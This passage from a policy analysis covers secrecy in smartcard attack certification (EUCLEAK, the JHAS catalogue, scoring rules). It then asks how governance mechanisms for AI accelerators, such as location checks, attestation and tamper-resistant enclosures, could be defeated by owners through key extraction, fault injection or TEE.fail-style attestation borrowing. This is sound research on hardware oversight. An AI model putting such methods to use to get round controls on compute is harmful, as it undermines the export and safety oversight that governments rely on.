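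JHAS may not have known of the attack. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the extended Euclidean algorithm, the method behind the vulnerable step. He quotes a 2020 academic article that described the algorithm as safe because nobody had published such an attack. But researchers had already attacked a close variant, and Roche was surprised that such a sensitive operation didn't always take the same time. Infineon's developers had also masked the step, so they knew it needed protection. If anything was unknown, it was probably how to get past the mask rather than the general danger.

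Laboratories may also have known about the danger but not tested this part of the code. Roche first examined a different step of the signature, the multiplication on the elliptic curve, and found nothing. An evaluator with limited time might have stopped there. In 2021, NinjaLab had published a side-channel attack on ECDSA in an older NXP chip, which Google used in its Titan security key. That attack needed about ten hours with the device, compared with a few minutes for EUCLEAK. Every laboratory then had good reason to re-examine signature software from other vendors, but the flaw in Infineon's library remained for another three years.

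Alternatively, a laboratory may have examined the step and judged an attack too difficult. Roche's experience makes this plausible. In 2023 he knew about the timing differences and the mask, but his attack failed and he gave up for several months. An evaluator who got equally far in the few months available could reasonably have decided that the mask was sufficient.

Even with generous values, the finished attack would score just under the 31 points a chip needs to pass at AVA_VAN.5. Identification might score 6 points for more than four months of work, 7 for experts in several fields, 3 for specialised equipment and 2 for the Feitian card as a little-known substitute for an open sample. Exploitation might add 4 points each for less than a week of work, an expert and the equipment. The total would be 30, and stricter values would give much less. Before Roche's work, though, an evaluator might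 have assumed that an attacker needed confidential information about the code. Even the lowest level of such information would have added at least 2 points, so that small misjudgement could have let the chip pass.

Limited scope is the weakest explanation for why the evaluations missed EUCLEAK. BSI's July 2025 report requires the chip to keep keys confidential during elliptic-curve operations and describes the library's countermeasures against side channels. Unless the earlier certificates were much narrower, the laboratory had to assess resistance to this kind of attack.

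The laboratories probably knew that the step was sensitive and trusted the mask, either after limited testing or without testing it at all. Confidential documents could settle the question.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| JHAS didn't know of the attack | No comparable attack in any edition of the restricted catalogue before April 2024 | Certification bodies, JHAS members |
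| Laboratories knew of it but didn't try it on this code | An older catalogue entry, and test reports that don't cover this step | Certification bodies, laboratories |
| A laboratory tried it and rated it too difficult | Measurements of this step, with a score of 31 or more or a reason for calling the attack impractical | The laboratory, BSI, Infineon |
| The evaluation excluded it | A full security target or test plan that leaves out this step | The laboratory, BSI, Infineon |

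Outsiders could also measure old chips from Infineon's competitors. If most competitors had long used a longer mask or a constant-time method, vendors probably understood the danger. If many had the same weakness, JHAS as a whole is more likely to have missed it. Roche partially checked one Feitian product that used Feitian's own library, and its signals looked quite different from Infineon's, but one product is not enough to draw a conclusion from.

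BSI could answer more simply by stating publicly which explanation was right. The attack has been public since 2024, so a short statement would reveal little that could help an attacker.

### From a certification agency to NinjaLab

At least one person connected with EUCLEAK, Victor Lomné, had earlier worked on the certification side, and he presented ANSSI's tutorial on smartcard certification in 2016. By 2021 he was publishing with Roche, with whom he wrote the paper on Google's Titan key. Roche thanks him for help throughout the EUCLEAK project. Lomné took apart the whole YubiKey 5 series, which helped Roche choose a model to attack, and found the development kits for the two newer Infineon products.

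This shows that people can move from the closed system to public research, but not that they bring confidential knowledge with them. Roche describes how he reconstructed Infineon's software from measurements, including the failed attempts, and someone with inside information about the flaw would hardly have needed two years. A former agency expert more likely brings practical skill and an understanding of how laboratories work, including where they tend to look. Confidentiality agreements can't easily stop people from using such experience.

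Once the attack was public, it spread without any such personal link. In late 2024 the security company NCC Group was asked to reproduce it, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the company's hardware team succeeded. NinjaLab's published account was apparently enough for an experienced team to work from, though a published account of an invasive attack might not be.

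## More open and more closed ways of pooling attack knowledge

Competitors also share knowledge of attacks in forums other than JHAS. GlobalPlatform runs an attack expert group and publishes the attack methods for PSA Certified, a security scheme for chips in connected devices. JHAS has two European sister groups, JTEMS for payment terminals and JEDS for embedded devices, and Japan has its own consortium for chip security. Some of these groups disclose much more than others, and comparing them helps in judging how much of the secrecy around smartcard attacks is necessary.

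| Arrangement | Who may join | What outsiders can read | Who runs it | What a new attack triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHAS | Vendors, laboratories, certification bodies, end users | Rating guide | Eurosmart, for SOG-IS; possibly moving to the EUCC ISAC | Discussion of its rating, then a later edition of the restricted catalogue |
| GlobalPlatform's expert group | Any GlobalPlatform member with suitable experts | Entry rules and general approach | GlobalPlatform | No published procedure |
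| PSA Certified | No expert membership; laboratories need approval | The full attack catalogue | GlobalPlatform | A possible revision of the catalogue |
| JTEMS and JEDS | For JTEMS: terminal makers, laboratories, certification bodies, payment schemes | Rating guide | SOG-IS certification bodies | Joint analysis under a shared procedure |
| Japan's consortium | Laboratories, system integrators, card and chip vendors | No known catalogue of its own | Industry, with government backing | No published procedure |

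### GlobalPlatform's open and closed catalogues

O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's expert group, says it is open to members from any country and of any membership class. It also invites national bodies and other certification schemes. This is formally broader than the EUCC ISAC, which expects companies to certify products in Europe. The group is closed in other respects, since it limits each member to two people, requires a confidentiality agreement and uses encrypted messages.

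The group's planned output includes a catalogue of hardware and software attacks, with advice on which ones apply to which products. O'Donoghue stresses that this is only guidance and that the evaluator must work independently. The warning is sensible for any such catalogue, because a laboratory that only works through a list will miss attacks that aren't on it.

GlobalPlatform took the opposite approach with PSA Certified. In December 2025 it released *PSA Certified Attack Methods*, a 60-page catalogue that anyone may pass on "without restriction". It covers 32 attack methods, from exploiting open debugging ports to invasively probing a chip's memory. GlobalPlatform wrote it mainly for evaluation laboratories, but also for chip vendors and companies that build products on certified chips.

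Publication probably did little harm, because much of the material was already public. GlobalPlatform's references include a 2016 Black Hat talk and academic papers on bank cards and Tesla's keyless entry system. The scheme also mainly protects against software attacks that an attacker can repeat on many devices. So the catalogue shows that laboratories can work from a public list of known attacks, but not that publishing an unknown attack on bank cards would be safe.

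GlobalPlatform uses JHAS's scoring points but drops the factor for open samples, because it assumes that an attacker can buy chips before anyone has loaded keys into them. It also leaves out the highest levels for time, expertise and product knowledge. Under GlobalPlatform's scheme, an attack that takes several experts more than four months in each phase would score seven points fewer for time and expertise than under the smartcard guide, so the two schemes can reach different results.

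### Payment terminals and other devices with security boxes

Payment terminals are larger than smartcards and rely partly on a protective case, or "security box", that detects attempts to open it. The Joint Interpretation Working Group's draft press release *European Governmental IT security organisations extend Common Criteria security evaluations* (February 2008) announced JTEMS, which was open to terminal makers and experienced European laboratories. The certification bodies wanted to repeat the success of their two smartcard subgroups, which they said they had created at Eurosmart's request.

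Payment schemes also joined the group. Before that, each had set its own rules for terminals and could respond quickly to new attacks without consulting anyone. Blum (2013), writing for BSI in *JTEMS*, described the group as a "confidential forum". It took about a year and a half to make real progress, because members had to agree on rules for exchanging confidential information, vendors were sceptical, and everyone had other work. Public money for a French group of laboratories and vendors helped, since that group's activity motivated the others. By 2013 members openly discussed problems with intellectual property.

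JTEMS copied the division between a public rating guide and a confidential catalogue. The group decides how to classify its information and recommends who may receive it, while the certification bodies decide through the JIWG whether to publish it. People who benefit from secrecy therefore make the first decision about it, though public authorities can overrule them.

JTEMS also left the clearest public record of the response to a new attack. After outside researchers demonstrated attacks on payment terminals at Black Hat Europe in 2012, the members discussed how to respond, which led to a written procedure for security events. The closed forum apparently had no agreed procedure before then. According to Blum, the procedure is meant to let qualified SOG-IS participants monitor and analyse any new attack that may affect Common Criteria evaluations and reach a common conclusion. That wording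 would cover smartcards as well.

The catalogues for these devices have a formal role in licensing. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) allows a certification body to test a laboratory's experts and equipment against the attack classes in the current confidential catalogue. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) refers only to the public rating guide for attack scenarios. The catalogue may well still be in use, but an EU rule that cites a public document is easier for outsiders to understand and challenge. The newer guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), credits industry input through JEDS.

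### Japan's consortium

Japan's economy ministry and IPA led the creation of the Japanese consortium. Its members were laboratories, system integrators, and card and chip vendors, according to AIST. The wider organisation dates from 2009 and has since expanded from smartcards to chips for all kinds of embedded devices, as Yoshida, its secretary-general, explained. AIST (2020) also presented a project, linked to JHAS and JEDS, to collect attack methods for connected devices.

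Japan's most useful addition is a test chip on which people can practise four classes of attack from the JHAS catalogue, which Sato (2015) described in a December 2015 presentation for IPA. Members of the consortium, members of JHAS and universities could use it. A university researcher could gain experience with relevant attacks without seeing the catalogue. This seems a good compromise, because people can learn skills on a practice chip without exposing a weakness in any product on sale. IPA also planned seminars at several levels, from an introduction for the general public to practical training for developers.

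### Criticisms of the JHAS method

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip payments, also uses the smartcard scoring method to define "High" resistance in its evaluations (EMVCo, 2025). O'Donoghue argues that the method works poorly for complex chips, and particularly for trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a processor that run sensitive code separately from the main operating system.

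O'Donoghue's first objection is that the method was designed for cards with shared keys. A modern phone chip usually has its own identity and key, so an attacker who extracts the key has broken only one phone, unless the attack also makes other phones easier to break. The current guide's rule on shared secrets partly addresses this, because an attack on individual keys already scores higher. But the score measures only the effort an attack takes, not the damage it does, and O'Donoghue notes that risk analysis isn't really a factor in the method.

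The second objection is that the method concentrates on physical attacks. The guide's text now covers software attacks at length, but its points still suit physical ones better. Samples and packaging, for example, matter when an attacker destroys chips but not when the attack is remote. Suppose a remote attack takes more than four months of work by several experts, using ordinary computers and public information. Identification earns 6 + 7 + 1 = 14 points. If anyone can then run the program in a few minutes, exploitation adds only 2 points for the computer. The total is 16, barely enough for AVA_VAN.2.

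Such a low score may be reasonable, because a program that anyone can run is dangerous however long it took to write. But the method hardly distinguishes a product that takes half a year of expert work to break from one that a competent programmer can break in a week. The general Common Criteria method gives far more weight to development time, with up to 19 points for more than six months. For software, O'Donoghue proposes levels based on the expertise, time and tools an attacker needs, from basic analysis with public tools to deep analysis with tools the attacker has built.

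Attacks with several steps are even harder to rate. O'Donoghue gives the example of a published attack on Qualcomm's TEE that combined four vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability scored between 6 and 8 points for identification. Adding the scores gives 24 to 32, which could place the attack in the highest band before anyone has repeated it. Rating the chain as one attack would give about 11 points, because the same expert and computer would count only once.

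Adding the scores exaggerates the effort, but treating the chain as a single task ignores the value of several independent defences. An evaluator who finds only the first of the four flaws also has to judge whether somebody will find the rest. O'Donoghue observes that most vulnerabilities are not exploitable and that successful remote attacks on TEEs are rare. An evaluator who fails a product over every small flaw would therefore fail many products that nobody could break.

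O'Donoghue also partly defends the method, noting that it focuses on smartcards because JHAS designed it for them, and that other schemes apply it elsewhere because there are few accepted alternatives. Schemes can also adjust how much resistance they require. Yoshida presented a Japanese set of requirements for inexpensive chips in sensors and surveillance cameras that uses AVA_VAN.2 instead of AVA_VAN.5. A lower threshold helps when the device has little to protect, but it doesn't make the score more meaningful for a valuable chip that faces mainly remote attacks.

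### The case for secrecy

Sato gave the fullest public argument for secrecy by someone close to the smartcard community. He thought attacks presented by outsiders should ideally be several years behind what the community knows, because that gap is the safety margin of certified products. He argued that the latest catalogue should stay within the community, and that members should have a grace period to adapt their designs before the catalogue becomes the formal basis for testing. He also thought a laboratory that invents an attack should teach it to other members first, perhaps in paid seminars, and publish it later without much detail.

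The argument depends on four premises:

- A description of the attack saves an attacker real effort.
- The members can keep the description to themselves.
- Defenders outside the group don't need it.
- Outsiders won't soon discover the attack on their own.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American legal scholar Peter Swire offers a way to weigh the first and third premises. He compares how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Publication improves security when it mainly helps defenders, as he expects with open-source software, while secrecy improves security when disclosure would mainly help attackers, as with a military plan. When disclosure would help both a great deal, he sees a case for sharing the information only with trusted defenders. JHAS is an example of this approach.

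Swire also argues that secrecy protects best against a first attack, and much less once attackers can try repeatedly, learn from their failures and share what they learn. Someone who buys smartcards can experiment on them at home unnoticed, so secrecy about a card's defences should become less effective fairly quickly. It should protect for longer against invasive attacks, because each failure may destroy a chip and waste days on an expensive machine.

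### What a description is worth to an attacker

How much work a description saves depends on the type of attack. EUCLEAK took about two years to develop, while the measurements on a finished product took minutes. A good description of such an attack saves nearly all the work. It saves less for an invasive attack, which also depends on equipment and manual skill.

Criminals sometimes use attacks that researchers have published. Sato recounted that in 2010 Cambridge researchers described an attack on chip-based bank cards that experts thought would be difficult to use in practice. In 2011 a criminal group in Belgium used it, with modified stolen cards. It isn't clear from this whether the criminals learned the method from the Cambridge paper or found it themselves, but either way banks had little time to respond after the paper was published.

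The catalogue may be less useful to an attacker than its secrecy suggests. Sato recommended that members keep discussions of test criteria fairly abstract, because they compete with one another and skilled people can understand each other without spelling out every step. If the catalogue follows the same principle, attackers would learn from a leak which ideas work and how difficult they are, but not exactly how to carry them out. That would still help them avoid spending time on ideas that don't work.

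### Whether members can keep it

A group can control who receives a document more easily than it can control what those people tell others. GlobalPlatform's limit of two experts per member reduces the number of people who receive confidential messages, but those experts have to tell their colleagues enough to design or test a chip. Employees also change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Admitting more laboratories and vendors makes the catalogue more useful to defenders but harder to keep secret.

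Some capable attackers may also have lawful access to the pooled attack methods. The JIWG's 2008 draft lists Britain's CESG among the certification bodies behind the smartcard work. CESG was then part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which has reasons to break into devices. There is no public evidence that any agency has misused attacks from JHAS. But a bank that worries mainly about criminals gains more from this secrecy than a foreign government that worries about other states does.

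This premise probably holds long enough to be useful against ordinary criminals. It is much weaker against a state, which can recruit an employee or already takes part in the group.

### Who else needs to know

Many defenders are outside the group, including software developers who build on certified chips, chip makers that haven't joined, academics who design countermeasures, and buyers. They can use the PSA Certified catalogue directly. A startup can check its design against 32 attacks before it pays a laboratory, and a researcher can cite an entry or point out a mistake.

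To obtain a licence for devices with security boxes, a new laboratory has to document its competence, pass an on-site audit and complete a pilot evaluation. Since the audit may use the current confidential catalogue, an applicant needs to know much of its content before becoming a full participant. Certification bodies probably share the catalogue with serious applicants, but the Joint Interpretation Library doesn't describe how or when. An applicant without a helpful certification body would be at a clear disadvantage to established laboratories, which helped to write the catalogue.

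Academics can't find out whether an attack they have discovered is new, so they may spend months on something that JHAS has already solved. If the industry replies that it already knew about the attack, they can't check that claim either.

Eurosmart gave such a reply in May 2018, the day after Gildas Avoine and Loïc Ferreira published an attack on SCP02, a protocol for sending protected data to smartcards. Eurosmart (2018) called it "a known attack but applied in a new context" and said product security was not affected. The attack was demanding because an attacker had to intercept messages, measure response times precisely and have the same secret data sent about 128 times to recover one byte. It revealed the data but not the key. Eurosmart said it had long recommended extra protection for SCP02, and GlobalPlatform had declared the protocol outdated two months earlier.

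The reply supports secrecy less than it first appears to. Eurosmart didn't say who had known of the attack or since when, and it may have meant only that the general technique was public. If the industry did understand the specific danger, SCP02 remained in use anyway. Eurosmart's advice shows that outsiders needed the information, because it told companies with existing card programmes to encrypt sensitive data separately, switch SCP02 off where they didn't need it, or prepare a move to a newer protocol. Eurosmart explained all this publicly in response to the publication.

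Buyers are the least able to check how a card was tested. The Joint Interpretation Library acknowledges that customers' confidence depends on knowing that the laboratory meets its requirements, and that otherwise they would have to examine detailed evaluation reports. Most buyers can't get those reports. A bank can confirm that a licensed laboratory tested a card, but not which attacks the laboratory tried or how close the card came to failing.

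JTEMS found a partial solution for its most powerful customers. Laboratories present their terminal evaluations to the payment schemes and discuss the remaining weaknesses with them. According to Blum, they also write a special report on those weaknesses for the schemes' risk management. Even this closed system's own practice therefore contradicts the claim that outside defenders don't need the details. Large buyers get them when they have enough influence to insist. A small country that buys passports has similar needs but much less influence.

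Disclosure helps these defenders only if they can act on it. A phone maker can send out an update within weeks, while a smartcard issuer often has to replace the card. Swire's comparison therefore supports openness for most connected devices and more caution for cards already in use. This roughly matches the difference between PSA Certified, which is more open, and JHAS, which is more closed.

### How long rediscovery takes

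Sato's safety margin exists only if the community is years ahead, and his own presentation gives reason to doubt that it is. He recalled that many people in the security business had considered physical attacks unrealistic as chip structures shrank, and that a 2010 Black Hat talk on reverse engineering a chip shocked them. That was the year of Tarnovsky's attack, and people with a lead of several years shouldn't have been so surprised. Sato also warned that the time between a conference talk and a real incident was getting shorter.

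Even a real lead over outsiders may be too short. A passport is typically valid for ten years, and its chip is older than the passport itself. If outsiders catch up after three or four years, the passport is vulnerable for most of its life. Sato conceded that the lead was hard to maintain for long-lived products. Secrecy gives vendors time to protect the next generation of chips, but it does little for cards already in use unless issuers replace them in that time.

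AI will probably shorten the lead further. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in judging how long it takes to find a vulnerability and build an attack. They are best suited to mainly analytical work, such as reconstructing software or searching measurements for a pattern. Somebody still has to prepare a fragile chip and operate an ion beam, so secrecy should lose its value sooner for software and side-channel attacks than for invasive ones.

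The same tools would also lower scores. Suppose several experts once needed more than four months to identify a side-channel attack, which scores 13 points for time and expertise. If one proficient person with an AI agent can do it in under a month, the attack scores only 5 for those factors. A chip that had passed with 34 points would fail with 26, although neither the chip nor the attack had changed. Laboratories can use the same agents, so they may find such attacks first, but only if they re-examine chips they have already certified.

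These considerations support a delay before publication more than permanent secrecy. The delay should be longest where users can't update the product and a description would save an attacker the most work. It should be short where defenders can install a fix or where outsiders are likely to find the attack soon anyway. Sato also advises laboratories to publish their attacks after a time, with more detail on the defence than on the attack.

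The catalogues don't seem to follow such a schedule. In 2020 the Joint Interpretation Library still listed the payment-terminal catalogue of June 2011 as confidential. Some of its entries may have remained dangerous after nine years, for example because old terminals were still in shops. But the certification bodies could review each entry after a fixed period and release those that no longer help attackers much. New laboratories and academics could then learn from them, and outsiders could compare what the group had known with what was public at the time.

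## How physical attacks on AI accelerators are found and reported today

AI accelerators are large chips that train and run AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Several proposals would build in mechanisms that report or limit where and how these chips run. Like a smartcard, such a chip would have to protect a secret from its own owner.

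### What a governed AI chip would do

The simplest mechanism is a location check. The chip uses its secret key to answer a random number from a trusted server, as a smartcard does for a terminal, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer.

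A chip could also sign reports about its use, such as how long it ran and how many other chips it worked with. Or it could require a licence that expires, and slow down or stop unless the issuer renews it.

Physical attacks threaten these mechanisms in different ways. An owner who extracts the secret key can put it in an ordinary computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. That computer can also sign false usage reports. Extracting a key from the chip does not help against an expiring licence, because the chip checks the licence using only the issuer's public key. The owner would instead have to make the chip skip the check, which is a typical aim of fault injection.

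The owner of a computer normally wants its security features to work, but the owner of a governed chip may be a smuggler or a smuggler's customer who wants to defeat them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips. Someone who bought a smuggled computer could attack its chips undisturbed for months.

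Lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies that use the internet to access chips in other countries. A location check wouldn't detect this, because the chip stays where it is allowed to be. Usage reports might detect it if they revealed enough about the customer or the work.

### Proposals for tamper-resistant hardware

Two American think tanks developed the idea in reports published in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that many of the necessary functions already existed in commercial chips but needed stronger security. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* examined renewable licences and limits on how many chips an owner could connect.

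*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called flexHEG. The design places the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work or enforce rules on it. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.

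If sensors detect tampering, the system wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. This prevents forgery, but a smuggler may only want the computing power, which would still be usable if the AI chip worked without the key. The design can therefore optionally destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Having an accelerator disable itself when its sensors detect tampering makes false alarms very expensive. A bank can replace a smartcard that disables itself by mistake for a few euros, while a data centre would lose an accelerator worth thousands of times more. Vendors and customers would both want less sensitive sensors, which would make attacks harder to detect. The enclosure would also be difficult to seal completely because it must let out a lot of heat and carry fast data connections.

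Some versions need no such enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, also covers changes to software and firmware, and hardware that manufacturers could add to existing accelerators. A software version could be installed on chips already in use, but it would probably be the easiest for an owner with physical access to defeat.

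The guarantee processor would ideally have an open-source design, which outsiders could inspect for mistakes and hidden functions. They would learn little about the enclosure this way. It is meant to be tamper-proof, but to find out how close a product comes, somebody would have to attack finished units and ruin quite a few. The closest existing experience is probably with the security boxes of payment terminals.

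### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the main American bill on location checks for AI chips, and it is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version, and in July 2026 senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China's government denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

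On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last needed to attach them to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and observers expected the defence bill's text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

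As Faisal explained, the act would make the Commerce Department set rules for either tracking the location of advanced AI chips that leave the United States or keeping count of them. How much physical security this requires depends on the method. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, would accept several methods, which differ in how much an owner would gain by stealing a chip's key.

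| Method in the July 2025 draft | What it relies on | What a stolen key would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | An inspector who sees the chips | Little, if the inspector examines the hardware itself |
| Periodic certification by an American-based company or its subsidiary | The company's continuous control of the chips | Little, as long as the company really has control |
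| A signal to a trusted "landmark" server | The chip's key and the timing of its reply | A great deal, because another computer could answer |

The draft also lets the Commerce Secretary approve other mechanisms. The government could therefore enforce the law for years with inspections and paperwork, without relying on any chip to resist tampering by its owner.

A later amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to introduce the requirement. Chips would then need a mechanism that permits location verification before anyone could export them or transfer them within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use technology "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. If this wording survives, it will favour software for existing chips over a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would take years to design and test.

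In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that NVIDIA's staff had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA never put this in writing for Foster and didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

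The two statements may be about different things. A GPU that responds to a server is easy to build, since it already has a network connection and can sign messages. It is much harder to build one whose responses are still accurate after its owner has spent six months attacking it, and Foster's account doesn't suggest that NVIDIA promised that.

### NVIDIA's own location checks

In December 2025 NVIDIA took a step towards tracking through software by announcing an optional service that data centres could use to monitor their GPUs. The service could read data from a GPU but not change its settings. NVIDIA added that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

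On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rule will apply to "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States. NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify the location and identity of its products, and says it already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. The company will also keep visiting customers to check that the chips are still there.

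The identity check uses attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what it is and which firmware it runs. According to NVIDIA's description of the service, a program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them using a certificate stored on the device, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand. The description is much vaguer about location, which it mentions mainly as a way to group machines on a dashboard.

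The check should catch altered firmware and GPUs falsely presented as genuine, as long as the signing key stays secret. It works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, but can't attest it.

A smuggler could also not install the program. NVIDIA would notice that a registered GPU was not reporting, and could ask the customer or send an inspector. That would be useful even if nobody could tell where the GPU had gone. This check works less well if the buyer has extracted the key, because the missing GPU could then seem to report every day from its old address.

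NVIDIA has published the program's source code, so customers can see what data it collects, but they can't judge from the code how well the GPU protects its key. NVIDIA also plans a new team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers. The team could look for physical attacks, but NVIDIA would decide who heard about the results.

### The TEE.fail attacks

On servers, a trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a customer run a program on somebody else's machine without revealing the data to the machine's operator. The industry calls this confidential computing, and NVIDIA offers a version for GPUs. The best public evidence on how these systems fail comes from TEE.fail, research by Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company.

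In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data always gave the same encrypted result, and the repetitions revealed secrets. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains this weakness as a tradeoff for protecting terabytes of memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes.

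The consequences differed between the vendors:

- **Intel:** the team extracted the key with which a fully updated server proves that it is genuine. With that key they could sign false attestations for any computer.
- **AMD:** they extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine, on processors with AMD's newest defence against related software attacks.
- **NVIDIA:** they presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run AI programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

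For the NVIDIA result, the team forged the Intel part of the evidence and took the GPU part from a genuine GPU. This shows that evidence from a genuine GPU can be used to authenticate a machine that doesn't contain that GPU, if the link between GPU and machine depends on another company's processor. It doesn't show that anyone can extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

This kind of borrowing would be a bigger problem for a governed chip's usage reports than for its location checks. One machine could do forbidden work while a GPU elsewhere supplied clean reports. A well-designed location check would be harder to fool this way, because that GPU would still have to be close enough to the server to answer in time.

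The equipment cost less than $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues concluded that hobbyists could assemble it from second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Operators of some affected systems had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. WireTap, a related attack published four weeks earlier, also cost less than $1,000. It took under 45 minutes to obtain a signing key from a server with an older type of memory, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

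The smartcard rating guide isn't meant for servers, but it shows roughly how weak this protection is by smartcard standards. If identifying the attack took several kinds of expert more than four months, with public information, a few samples and standard equipment, it would score 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 points. If a proficient person could then repeat the attack within a day, exploitation would add 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. AVA_VAN.5 requires 31 points, so the total of 21 is ten short. Because one stolen Intel key can sign for any computer, an evaluator might also treat it as a shared secret and award nothing for exploitation, which would leave 14. The times and skill levels are guesses, but no plausible values would bring the total close to 31.

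The lower cost estimate also takes four points off the attack's score over the two phases, because the cheap setup counts as standard equipment, while one worth $170,000 would count as specialised. The old estimate came from published research, so an evaluator who relied on the literature would have made the same mistake.

### What the vendors did about it

The researchers told the vendors about the attack before publishing it. AMD's notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), thanks them for taking part in coordinated disclosure, in which researchers give a vendor time to respond before they go public. AMD posted the notice on 28 October 2025, the day the attack became public, and said it planned no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

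According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also considers the attack out of scope and indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update. They don't report a position from NVIDIA on physical attacks. They released the design of their equipment, as SecurityWeek noted, so others can check the result or repeat the attack on machines that can't be fixed.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, where the customer fears a hacked or curious operator but relies on the operator's locks and guards to keep strangers away from the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* accordingly describes such services as joint products of the chip vendor and the cloud company. The exclusion makes much less sense for blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server, and the two attacks caused the most trouble there. The WireTap researchers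 advised those networks to stop trusting arbitrary participants.

As in the blockchain networks, the owner of a governed AI chip would have both the machine and a motive to attack it. If vendors' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, they don't cover the attacker these chips most need to resist. A regulator therefore could not assume that confidential computing, as vendors now define it, is secure enough for location checks or usage reports.

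The main remedy for TEE.fail doesn't work for smuggled chips either. Since the disclosure, many of the affected services have started to verify that a server is in a trustworthy data centre, or plan to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. This works when someone reliable can vouch for the location, but nobody can do that for a smuggled chip, whose location is what the regulator wants to find out.

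### Who tests accelerators and who hears the results

A smartcard vendor can't get an AVA_VAN.5 certificate without treating the cardholder as a possible attacker. A useful certificate for an accelerator would likewise have to cover physical attacks by the owner and include the part of the chip that holds the signing key. NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence doesn't name a laboratory that has tested its resistance to such attacks, and neither that description nor AMD's notice rates the effort needed to extract a key. Vendors may have commissioned such tests and kept the results confidential. That would help their engineers, but a regulator couldn't rely on results it hasn't seen.

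Academic researchers reported the TEE.fail findings to the affected companies before they became public. AMD's notice covers only AMD's products and doesn't mention discussions with other vendors, though the vendors' engineers may well have talked privately. Coordinated disclosure doesn't require vendors to consult each other, so each can decide on its own whether an attack is in scope and how difficult it is.

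This process gave the public a detailed account of a serious attack, including its actual cost, which the smartcard system rarely provides. But it depended on outsiders choosing to examine these processors. University researchers can buy a server and second-hand electronics for such work, but they would find it much harder to destroy dozens of accelerators in an invasive attack. A lack of published attacks on GPU key storage would therefore be poor evidence that the storage is secure.

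The Chip Security Act might provide another source of information. The August 2025 amendment includes a duty for export-licence holders to notify the government, presumably about chips that have gone missing or been altered. Officials could learn from such reports that smugglers had found a working attack, but they would still need someone to reproduce it, work out which other chips it affects and warn the manufacturers.

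## Whether a closed attack forum could serve governed AI chips

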